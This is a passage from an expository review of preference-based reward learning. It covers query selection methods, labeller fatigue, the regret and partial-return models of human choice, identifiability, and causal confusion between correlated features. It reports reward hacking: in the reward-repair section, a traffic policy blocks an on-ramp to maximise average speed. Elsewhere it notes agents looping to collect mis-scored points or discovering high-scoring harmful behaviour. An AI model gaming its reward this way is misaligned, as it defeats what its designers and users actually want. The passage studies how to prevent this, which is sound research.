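- Medoid selection takes the 200 best pairs, sorts them into ten clusters of similar pairs, and asks about the most central pair in each cluster.
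- Boundary medoid selection does the same but first discards every pair that is not at the outer edge of the 200, which spreads the questions further apart.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs among the 200, drops the less informative one, and repeats this until ten remain.

Greedy selection and successive elimination always keep the single best question in the batch, so Bıyık and Sadigh could prove a guarantee for them. With batches of ten, these methods need at most 23 times as many questions as the best possible one-at-a-time strategy to remove 90% as much volume. The bound is very pessimistic because the proof assumes that the other nine questions in each batch contribute nothing. The 2024 paper replaces these rules of thumb with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ from one another. Bıyık and colleagues adapted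 it to favour informative questions as well, and it performed best of the methods they tried.

In a batch of ten, the algorithm chooses the tenth question without the answers to the first nine, so a larger batch saves waiting time but usually requires more questions in total.

### Making pairs worth comparing

No selection rule helps if the available trajectories don't differ in anything that matters. If the laptop sits in a far corner of the desk, no sensible route passes near it, so the person's choices can't show how much they care about laptops. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the program rearrange the scene. In one of its test tasks, which is very close to the coffee example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table cluttered with a laptop, a phone, fruit and other objects.

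To generate a question, CRED first draws several very different sets of weights from the belief and plans the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. One might be the best route for someone who cares mainly about speed, and the other for someone who worries about electronics. An outer search repeats this for different arrangements of the objects and keeps the arrangement that yields the most informative pair.

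In simulation, the learned rewards on the coffee task reached a correlation of 0.979 with the true rewards. Tung and colleagues then recruited 25 people, who each answered six queries per task with each of three methods. On the coffee task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in random scenes, and 0.51 with a method that varied the behaviour of a single policy trained on the current average estimate. On a delivery task with different kinds of terrain, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, in the same order. The differences were statistically significant except the one between CRED and random trajectories on the coffee task. Participants also found CRED's pairs the easiest to choose between.

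The researchers could calculate these correlations because they had told the participants which preferences to follow. On the table task, they told participants to avoid passing over electronics, and the "true" reward weights were −2 for electronics and −0.1 for fruit. The study therefore shows that people can convey a preference they were given in six answers. People who have to work out their own preferences while answering might need more. The nested search also takes a lot of computation.

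*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes another way to get useful pairs, called preference-based reward repair. It starts with a designer's reward function, which is probably wrong somewhere. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward function and collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as an older controller. Suppose the coffee robot's designer rewarded speed and forgot the laptop. The new policy carries the mug over the keyboard and the old controller goes around it, so the pair exposes the mistake that the reward function encourages.

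The program learns a correction that it adds to the designer's reward. Many corrections could explain why the person preferred the old controller's route, including one that raises the reward for everything the old controller did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the usual loss. One discourages any correction to pairs that the designer's reward function already ranked correctly. The other discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory in pairs that the reward function ranked wrongly, so the program mostly lowers the reward of the rejected trajectory.

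The experiments covered simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small gardening game. In the traffic task, the designer's reward was the average speed of the cars, and the trained policy learned to block the on-ramp so that no slow cars could merge. After two rounds of repair, the method did better than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched the best one on traffic. The final policies beat the reference policy on all four, and the method also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy. The same pairs gave worse and less stable results with the ordinary loss, so the choice of pairs accounted for only part of the improvement.

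A formula answered all of these queries by comparing whole trajectories. An insulin trajectory lasts 5,760 steps, so a person would need a summary to choose between two of them, and the choice would then depend on what the summary left out.

### The person answering

Information gain favours questions that are easy to answer, but they can discourage the person answering. Dennler and colleagues point out that once the estimate is nearly right, the program picks trajectories that differ greatly but that the estimate rates as equal. These are usually mediocre. The coffee robot might keep offering a reckless sprint and a very long detour even after it has learned roughly what the person wants, so the person sees no sign of progress.

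CMA-ES-IG builds on an existing search method that samples trajectories around a current best guess and moves the guess towards the ones people rank highly. Those samples tend to look alike, which makes them hard to rank, so CMA-ES-IG draws many samples, sorts them into clusters and shows the centre of each. In the user study, people ranked three trajectories at a time. Each ranking contains three pairwise choices. The program models it as the person picking the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, also considers letting people pick the best of many options or answer on a scale.

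Fourteen people used CMA-ES-IG, information gain and a third method to teach a robot arm how to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot how to gesture. On a scale from 0 to 8 for how well the robot seemed to adapt, they gave CMA-ES-IG 5.18 and information gain 4.48. They also ranked CMA-ES-IG first overall and information gain last. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so this part of the study could not measure accuracy. In simulations with known preferences, information gain was more accurate with four or eight features, and CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. For a small problem like the coffee robot, a designer may have to choose between learning faster and keeping the person willing to continue.

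People also get tired. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans. One called the work "incredibly tedious". Another missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Some changed their criteria partway through because they had not known what the robot could do. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over because it would be unable to pick it up, but cared less about collisions after later videos showed it picking up a fallen can.

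Lyu and colleagues built a labelling tool to address these problems. It begins with pairs that show the full variety of trajectories, so that people can settle on their criteria early. It has buttons that jump to key moments, such as collisions, and charts that show where a trajectory is unusual. It sometimes repeats an earlier pair and either praises the person for a consistent answer or suggests a break. In a study with 42 people, half used this tool and half used a plain interface. Each person compared 105 different pairs and saw 10 of them again.

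People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time with the plain interface and 89% of the time with the new one. If people make independent mistakes at a constant rate, those figures correspond to error rates of about 12% and 6%. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for only 5%. The average labelling session was longer with the new interface, at 31 minutes compared with about 22. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence, so people's confidence is a poor guide to their consistency.

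People can also answer consistently but inaccurately. The charts highlight whichever feature of a trajectory is furthest from the average, and people who rely on the charts may be consistent because they keep judging by the highlighted feature. The study changed the order of the pairs, the charts, the buttons and the feedback at the same time, so it can't show which changes helped.

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to learn more from each decision by having people compare groups of behaviours. Their interface arranges up to about 200 short behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups and picks the better one, and the program converts this choice into preferences between individual behaviours. For example, a group of five and a group of eight produce eight preferences, with every behaviour appearing at least once. Policies trained on all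 possible pairs, 40 in this example, often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used both the group interface and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of them were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs, but it required more mental effort. The resulting policies scored 60.9% higher on average, but with only ten people the difference was not statistically significant.

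Part of the benefit may come from letting people choose what to compare. In simulations that fixed the number of preferences, groups picked by ensemble disagreement did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups picked to cover the whole range from bad to good behaviour did slightly better than pairs, though not significantly. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. If people only compare standing with lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still, which people can look for if they see all the behaviours at once.

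A person can also stop asking for improvements once the results are good enough. Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023), in *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, use live comparisons to guide a software agent that pursues several goals at once. Their example is a household robot with two possible schedules. One finishes the dishes by 9:30 and the vacuuming by 10:30, and the other finishes the vacuuming by 9:45 and the dishes by 10:15. Someone who wants everything done soon will pick the second schedule, but someone who needs clean plates for breakfast will pick the first. Their program, pref-MCTS, fits a neural network to such choices. The network can represent conditions that a weighted sum can't, such as a goal that matters only if the agent also achieves another. The program then simulates many possible continuations of the agent's work and follows the ones that the network scores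 highest.

Pref-MCTS draws its pairs at random from a pool of schedules. Each round adds new schedules planned with the preferences learned so far, and the person can stop whenever they are satisfied. Dann and colleagues report that participants strongly preferred the resulting schedules after a limited number of comparisons and did not find the questions burdensome. Random pairs may be good enough for an agent that can quickly produce better plans.

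## What people judge when they compare

Suppose the coffee robot shows two one-second clips. In the first, the mug moves towards the keyboard but doesn't reach it, and in the second it moves away. Neither clip includes any time beside the laptop, so each loses 0.2 points, and the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that the person will pick either one with probability 0.5. Most people would probably pick the second clip, because they can see that the mug in the first is heading for the keyboard.

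Nearly all the methods described so far assume that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within the segments. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that people are more likely to compare regrets, which measure how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. The wrong assumption can lead the program to misinterpret even a careful and honest answer.

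### Four ways to score a segment

Suppose each step in a task has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One segment moves two steps closer to the goal and the other moves two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so a program that assumes people compare segments by partial return predicts that they will choose each one with probability 0.5.

The two segments differ in regret. At the start, the best total the agent can achieve is −5. After moving two steps closer, it has lost 2 points and needs 3 more steps, so it can still finish on −5, and its regret is 0. After moving two steps away, it has lost 2 points and needs 7 more steps, so the best it can do is −9, and its regret is 4. Under the regret model, the same formula applied to this difference of 4 gives a predicted probability of 0.98 that the person will pick the first segment.

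In general, write V(s) for the best total reward an agent can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) for the best it can expect once it has taken action a there. Then

regret = the sum over all steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

An optimal action adds nothing to a segment's regret, and any other action adds a positive amount. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between regret and partial return with two segments of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first segment has the higher partial return because the scrape loses points, but it also has far more regret.

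When actions have certain outcomes, regret is the same as the change in expected return with the sign reversed:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), treat judging by regret and judging by change in expected return as separate models, because they predict different choices when luck is involved. Suppose a safe option returns 0, while a bet has an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10. The bet loses 0.5 on average, so taking it is a mistake. If the bet happens to win, someone who judges by regret picks it over the safe option with probability 0.38, because it was still a bad decision. Someone who judges by change in expected return picks it almost every time.

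The fourth model allows for people who are wrong about what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call its score the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + the total the person expects to follow

In the five-step task, a person who knows the map expects a total reward of −3 after the first segment and −7 after the second, so the probability of choosing the first is again 0.98. Someone who wrongly believes that a shortcut begins where the second segment ends, and reaches the goal in one more step, scores the segments at −5 and −3. This person chooses the second segment, which leads away from the goal, with probability 0.88.

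The choice of model makes no difference when both trajectories start in the same situation and run until the task is over, and nothing is random. All four models then reduce to partial return, as they do for the direct and wide routes across the desk. The models differ on short clips, and they differ most in tasks such as chess, where the reward comes only at the end.

### The delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to judge the routes of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the trip. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on a square added 1 point, and a roadblock subtracted 1 more.

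The workers first learned these values as dollar amounts, from instructions that set the goal of making the van as much money as possible. Between instructions, they drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and they finished with two trips on the map from the study. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

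The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who at some point preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This left 50 people and 1,812 choices. The results therefore describe people who understood the task, about a third of those who tried it.

The researchers compared the two models by average cross-entropy loss, the same measure that programs use to fit reward models. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, partial return gave 0.62, and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the answers people chose. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained. The pairs were also harder than average because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the two models disagree.

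A second analysis doesn't depend on the exact formula. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the van that had improved its position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. So people take into account where a segment starts and ends, whether or not regret correctly describes how they do it.

To learn a reward function from regret, a program needs V, which changes every time the program adjusts its estimate of the rewards. Solving the whole task again after each adjustment would be slow. Knox and colleagues instead prepared a collection of policies and recorded how much brick, how many coins and so on each policy would encounter starting from every square. For any new set of rewards, the program can look up which of these policies does best and use its total reward to estimate V. This still takes more computation than partial return.

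The researchers first collected 1,437 choices. With these, the partial return model always produced policies worse than random driving, while the regret model always produced near-optimal ones, which the researchers define as more than 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible. They then collected 375 more choices solely to improve the partial return model. With about 180 or more choices from the combined set, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With between about 20 and 90, the regret model did so more often.

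### What unlimited choices could determine

The extra choices helped because partial return has a weakness that more data of the same kind could not have fixed. Knox and colleagues study this by imagining a person who follows one of the models and compares every possible pair of segments of a given length, over and over. They call a model identifiable if these answers are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the person's own, even if the reward values differ.

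Partial return fails this test for the bet described above. The agent should take the bet if winning pays 11, since it then gains 0.5 on average, but not if winning pays 9. But a person who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. A person who judges by regret prefers the bet when winning pays 11, even if it loses, and the safe option when winning pays 9, even if the bet wins.

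In principle, a program could tell whether a win is worth 11 or 9 from how often the person makes mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a person would pick the safe option over the win about 17 times in a million if the win is worth 11 and about 123 times in a million if it is worth 9. Real people press the wrong key far more often than that. Knox and colleagues regard relying on such a specific pattern of errors as a crutch.

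The problem can also arise without any luck. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step that loses 10 points, or in two steps that each lose the same number of points. The two-step route is better if each step loses 4 points, but worse if each loses 6. In both cases, a person who compares single steps by partial return prefers either of the smaller losses to the 10-point loss, so the answers never show which route the agent should take.

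Another weakness remains even when people make mistakes exactly as the formula assumes. Their choices don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so a program can add the same constant to every step without changing its predictions for equally long segments. In the five-step task, adding 2 points per step turns a penalty of 1 into a gain of 1, and the agent then earns more the longer it stays away from the goal. Regret avoids this problem because, once steps earn points, reaching the goal becomes a mistake and the regrets no longer fit the person's answers.

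The constant does no harm if every trajectory has the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often fix the length of their tasks. Delivery trips, however, can end at any time, so the extra 375 choices each paired a segment in which the trip ended early with one in which it didn't. The constant doesn't cancel when one segment has fewer steps than the other.

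If segments are a single step long, partial returns also contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less the person values a reward that comes later. The designer has to choose it without help from the data, and different choices can lead to different optimal policies.

The proof that regret is identifiable starts with unlimited answers to every pair, which let a program that assumes the person judges by regret match the person's choice probabilities exactly. The person picks the segment with less regret more than half the time, and picks each equally often when their regrets are equal, so the answers rank all the segments by regret. The lowest possible regret is 0, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have it. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each situation, and this determines the optimal policies. The proof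 holds whether or not the person makes mistakes, and it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. However, it assumes that the person judges by regret and it requires answers to every pair, which no real data set contains.

Methods that assume people judge by partial return have worked well, which is puzzling if people don't judge that way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A program that assumes partial return looks for a score for each step so that the totals predict people's choices. If people actually judge by regret, the score it finds for each step is the negative of that step's regret. In the five-step task, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. An agent that treats these scores as rewards does best by always taking the optimal action, which is what the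 person wanted. It may learn faster than it would from the true rewards, because each mistake lowers its score immediately.

This works perfectly only if the best action in every situation scores exactly 0, and learned scores contain errors. If going round in a circle scores slightly more than 0, the agent can collect points forever instead of finishing the task. If every circle scores less than 0, the agent will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs with computed choices, the researchers compared agents that used the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action each time. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the scores of the circles correctly predicted which would do better.

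The researchers reduced but did not eliminate the error by adding zero-score steps after the end of the task. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest. Contrastive preference learning also avoids it, because it doesn't use its scores as rewards.

### People who don't know the best action

A person judging by regret has to know what the agent should have done. Knox and colleagues accept that people are less likely to know this where they have less expertise, but point out that learning from demonstrations often relies on a similar assumption. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares. Regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

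That answer is reasonable for a small map and a list of prices that people have just learned, but less convincing for a task that the agent understands better than the person does. The identifiability proof doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that people's choices already rank segments by their true regret. If people mistake a poor action for the best one, a program that treats their choices as correct will learn to repeat the mistake. Marklund and Van Roy consider this a serious weakness, since one reason for building AI systems is to help with decisions that people can't make well on their own.

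In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. The person comparing its trajectories believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, next to the treasure. The person therefore prefers a trajectory that goes to the left edge, which is actually a dead end. A program that models the grid correctly, and assumes that the person does too, can only infer that the person wants the robot to be on the left, when the person wants it to reach the treasure.

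A program that assumes bootstrapped return can explain the person's choices in another way, because it fits two functions, one for the reward at each step and one for the total reward the person expects to follow from each situation. The program can tell them apart because the expectation counts only once, at the end of a segment. If two segments end in the same situation, the expectations cancel and the choice depends on the rewards alone. In the treasure example, the program can learn that the person has high expectations of the left edge but attaches no reward to being there. In chess, it can learn that a player wants to capture the queen only as a way of winning.

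Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes what the person wants over the long run. The second is that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and that they imagine the segment's effects eventually wearing off. Taken literally, the second assumption rules out permanent effects, such as a ruined laptop that nobody ever replaces. However, the researchers show that adding fictitious situations to the task can cover some preferences that would otherwise violate this assumption.

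Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens if the program uses the wrong model of how people choose. The table shows whether they found that a program with unlimited human choices to learn from would learn a reward function that matches what the person wants. The results for people who judge by regret are for a program that has accurate information about how the environment works.

| How the person judges | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
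|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes partial return as a special case, in which the person expects nothing to follow. Assuming partial return when the person judges by bootstrapped return can be harmful, even if the person's expectations are correct. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads somewhere the person values at 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads somewhere the person values at −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so the person usually picks the first. If this pair comes up often enough, a program that assumes partial return will learn that the first action earns more.

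The drawback is that the program has twice as much to learn. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the average error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game. Learning was slower when expectations had more influence on the choices, and faster when all the segments ended in the same situation.

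These simulations involved no people, so they can't show whether bootstrapped return describes human choices. Knox and colleagues came close to testing this with a model that added the best achievable future total to the partial return. Reward functions learned with regret did as well as those learned with that model, or better. But their subjects had just been taught the rules of the game, so the result is weak evidence about people with false beliefs.

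### Changing how people choose

In their paper on influencing people, revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the model that the program assumes, rather than looking for a model that fits people better. They used the delivery game again, taught everyone the rewards, and compared three interventions with control groups.

The simplest method was to display the relevant number next to each segment. One group of 39 people saw the partial return, labelled "score". A group of 43 saw the regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the two totals used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers.

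In the second experiment, ten people per group learned to apply one of the models. They practised calculating either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks segments by regret when the segments start from the same square. They then judged 18 practice pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and were told which considerations to ignore. The question in the real comparisons also named the quantity they had learned.

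The third intervention changed only the question people were asked. Each group had nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had chosen these questions by voting among themselves.

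The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, first for the control group and then for the group encouraged to follow that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
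| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted more choices than partial return did, which supports the 2022 result with new participants. However, mostly the same team ran both studies, and three of the four groups judged the same delivery map.

Displaying the numbers had large effects, and the choices of both groups that saw them produced better reward functions than the control group's. Part of the difference may come from the pairs each group compared. A second round of data collection gave each group that saw numbers more than 1,000 additional pairs in which one trip ended early, but gave the control group only 375. The researchers acknowledge that the method is also impractical, because it requires the reward function that the choices are supposed to reveal.

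Training people to follow either model worked in the delivery game, where everyone judged the same 500 pairs. But the answers from the group trained on partial return still produced poor reward functions, because the pairs included too few trips that ended early and the program had trouble with the constant described above. The results improved when the researchers added 50 computed answers about such trips.

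In practice, people would have to learn the model on one task and use it on another. In another experiment, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged a spaceship's routes in a game with different rewards. The partial return training carried over, but the regret training had no measurable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game. The regret group rated their difficulty concentrating at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group, and rated themselves worse at the calculation. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already matched regret fairly well.

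Even so, the regret group's choices led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's. The reason is unclear, since the training hadn't made people follow regret any more closely. With ten people per group, the difference may have been due to chance.

Rewording the question had a modest, statistically significant effect for partial return and no significant effect for regret. The researchers then added tunnels to the map that sent the van to a random exit, so regret was no longer equivalent to change in expected return. They asked two new questions, each of ten people, and neither moved choices significantly towards its intended model. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage choices based on change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards regret.

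### Measuring preferences or shaping them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express what they want, without changing what they want. They could check this in their experiments because everyone learned the same prices and they could compare each learned policy with the best possible one. If the training had only taught people the prices better, their choices should have fitted both models better. Instead, each kind of training mainly improved the fit to its own model.

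There is a good case that telling people what to judge improves the measurement, because the designer then knows what the answers are about. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide whether to judge the outcome, the decision or the likely future, and the program interprets all the answers in the same way. Christiano and colleagues were already steering people when they told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen".

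But training can also lead people to give answers they don't fully agree with. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained on partial return in the delivery game averaged 4.2 out of 7, and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. In the spaceship game the averages were 4.8 and 6.6, yet the partial return group's choices matched their rule 86% of the time. These answers are still useful if the program treats them as reports of the score so far, but misleading if anyone takes them to show which route people would want the agent to follow.

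The risk is greater when people are judging by their own values, because there are no known correct rewards to check against. Any number shown to them would have to come from the designer or the reward model, and people who followed it would appear to confirm it. Feedback on practice answers has a similar problem, unless the practice task has agreed rewards. Rewording the question interferes least, but it would be sensible to test a new wording on a task with known rewards before using it to find out what people want.

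Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking more than one kind of question and telling the program which kind each answer responds to. People who judge outcomes can tell it that winning a lottery is better than losing, and people who judge decisions can tell it that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the coffee robot, answers about outcomes would show how much worse a spill is than a delay, while answers about decisions would show whether the robot should have carried the mug over the keyboard at all, even when nothing spilled.

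## Why a choice does not reveal its reason

The person at the desk might say they picked the wide route because it stays clear of the laptop. This could mean that clearance predicts the choice, causes it, or serves some purpose. A program must distinguish between these meanings to infer what the person would want in other situations.

Clearance, the distance a route keeps from the laptop, predicts the choice if it is enough to guess which route the person will pick. But if every route that stays far from the laptop is also slow, duration predicts the choice equally well, even if the person never thinks about time.

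Clearance causes the choice if changing it, and nothing else, would change what the person picks. Testing this takes an experiment, such as slowing the direct route until both routes take nine seconds and then asking again. People may not know what causes their choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, mention that people may systematically rate the left-hand option higher. An option's position on the screen would then cause choices without serving any purpose.

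A purpose is what the person hopes to achieve. One person chooses the trajectory that keeps the mug away from the laptop to avoid damaging the laptop. Another chooses it because the owner gets annoyed when the robot reaches across. Both choose it because of the distance between the mug and the laptop, but they want different things once the situation changes. Only the second person still wants the detour if the laptop is broken and waiting to be recycled, and only the first still wants it if the owner has gone home.

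The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes motivating reasons, for which a person acts, from normative reasons, which favour the action. If the laptop is waterproof, fear of damage can still be the person's motive, but it no longer favours the detour. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes preferences as the result of a person's motivating reasons and how the person weighs combinations of them. Reward learning has to infer these reasons and weights from the preference, but many combinations of reasons and weights lead to the same preference.

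Some researchers see this as a general weakness of using preferences to learn what people value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences mix values with other signals and contain no information about what justifies them.

### Two features that always go together

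Suppose the robot rates slowness as well as clearance from 0 to 1, since some people like the mug to move gently. The weight on clearance is c, as before, and the weight on slowness is g. So far the robot has slowed down whenever it made a detour, so the two ratings have always been equal. The wide route scores 0.9 on both and the direct route 0.2 on both. The difference between their total rewards is

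0.7c + 0.7g = 0.7 × (c + g)

The table shows what three sets of weights predict for this pair and a pair the robot has never shown. The new pair is a fast detour (clearance 0.9, slowness 0.1) and a slow crawl across the keyboard (clearance 0.1, slowness 0.9).

| Weight on clearance | Weight on slowness | Chance of picking the wide route over the direct one | Chance of picking the fast detour over the slow crawl |
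|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The general argument has four premises:

1. A strict choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information.
2. How well a reward function fits a choice depends only on the difference between the scores it gives the two trajectories shown.
3. Reward functions that agree on those differences therefore fit the choices equally well, however much they disagree about other trajectories.
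4. If two features always rise and fall together in the pairs shown, the differences depend only on the sum of their weights.

It follows that no number of such pairs can show which of the two features the person cares about.

The argument doesn't need its first premise, the one-bit limit, although that limit does make learning slow. People can give richer answers. A "tie" button raises the limit to about 1.6 bits, and a five-point scale of how strongly the person prefers one option raises it to 2.3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions earlier work on language models that uses such strength ratings, either to shift the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss or to give some comparisons more weight. But a person who strongly prefers the wide route still reveals only that c + g is large.

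Replacing the second premise with another model of how people choose does not help either. Partial return, regret and the other models in the previous section all compare whole routes from the same starting point in the same way.

### More data, better pairs and prior assumptions

Large datasets are a more serious objection to the third premise. *Preference Identification* (2018), a paper in economic theory, proves that a finite number of choices can reveal a person's preferences to any desired precision. The result requires suitable conditions on the options, the preferences and the sequence of pairs. If the robot only shows routes whose clearance equals their slowness, the person never judges a fast detour, and even a million choices won't show how much they value one. The paper also finds that utility functions, the economist's counterpart of reward functions, are harder to identify than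 preferences.

In practice, two features rarely match perfectly, so more data helps, but slowly. Suppose the differences in clearance and slowness between the paired routes have a correlation of 0.9 and vary equally. In a simple linear fit, estimating the gap between the two weights as precisely as their sum then takes 19 times as many comparisons. At a correlation of 0.99, it takes 199 times as many.

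Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on a reward model for a chatbot. They used answers that already had ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated choices from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters. They trained reward models on the text and the choices but not the ratings, and varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training data. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation, in which truthful answers tended to follow instructions less well.

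When the two ratings were uncorrelated in the training data, accuracy was 69.3% on familiar pairs and 64.5% on negatively correlated pairs. When their correlation was 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% and 57.8%. The negatively correlated pairs were harder even after training on uncorrelated data, so the correlation in training accounts for only about half of the final 10-point gap. The problem hardly shows in an ordinary test, because accuracy on familiar pairs falls by less than 2 points. In the full dataset, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.63.

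A designer can make the fourth premise false by building pairs that separate the features. If the robot shows the fast detour against the slow crawl, someone who cares only about clearance picks the detour with probability 0.83, and someone who cares only about slowness picks it with probability 0.17. One answer favours the right explanation by about 5 to 1, and three in a row favour it by about 120 to 1. A designer learns more about the reason from a few such pairs than from any number that don't separate the features, which is why CRED rearranges the objects on the table. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend deliberately varying the features of the options instead of collecting whatever comparisons users happen to make.

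This solution works only for features that somebody has thought to separate. Ten features that can each be high or low have 1,024 combinations. Purposes are harder to separate than features, because avoiding damage and avoiding annoyance favour the same routes across the desk. The designer can tell them apart only by changing the situation, for example by asking again when the owner is out. The reward function must also let the weight on clearance depend on whether the owner is there.

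The remaining option is to add assumptions. Many training programs penalise large weights. If c + g is 2, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when both are 1, so such a program splits the credit equally and rates the fast detour and the slow crawl as equally good. A designer who knows that coffee can ruin a keyboard could instead build in the assumption that all the weight belongs on clearance. That assumption would probably be right, but it would come from the designer, not the choices. The person's stated reason could also supply the missing information, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds one to each comparison.

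Wrong weights do not always matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome. *CIVIL* (2025) makes a similar point about robots that learn by imitation. A robot with the wrong weights performs just as well if the correlations in its training data continue to hold. Those correlations are unlikely to hold in reinforcement learning, because the agent tries new behaviour and keeps whatever raises its score. If a slow crawl across the keyboard scores well, the agent can discover it even though nobody has compared it with another trajectory.

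### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of reward misidentification. It showed how badly an agent can behave even when its reward model predicts choices well.

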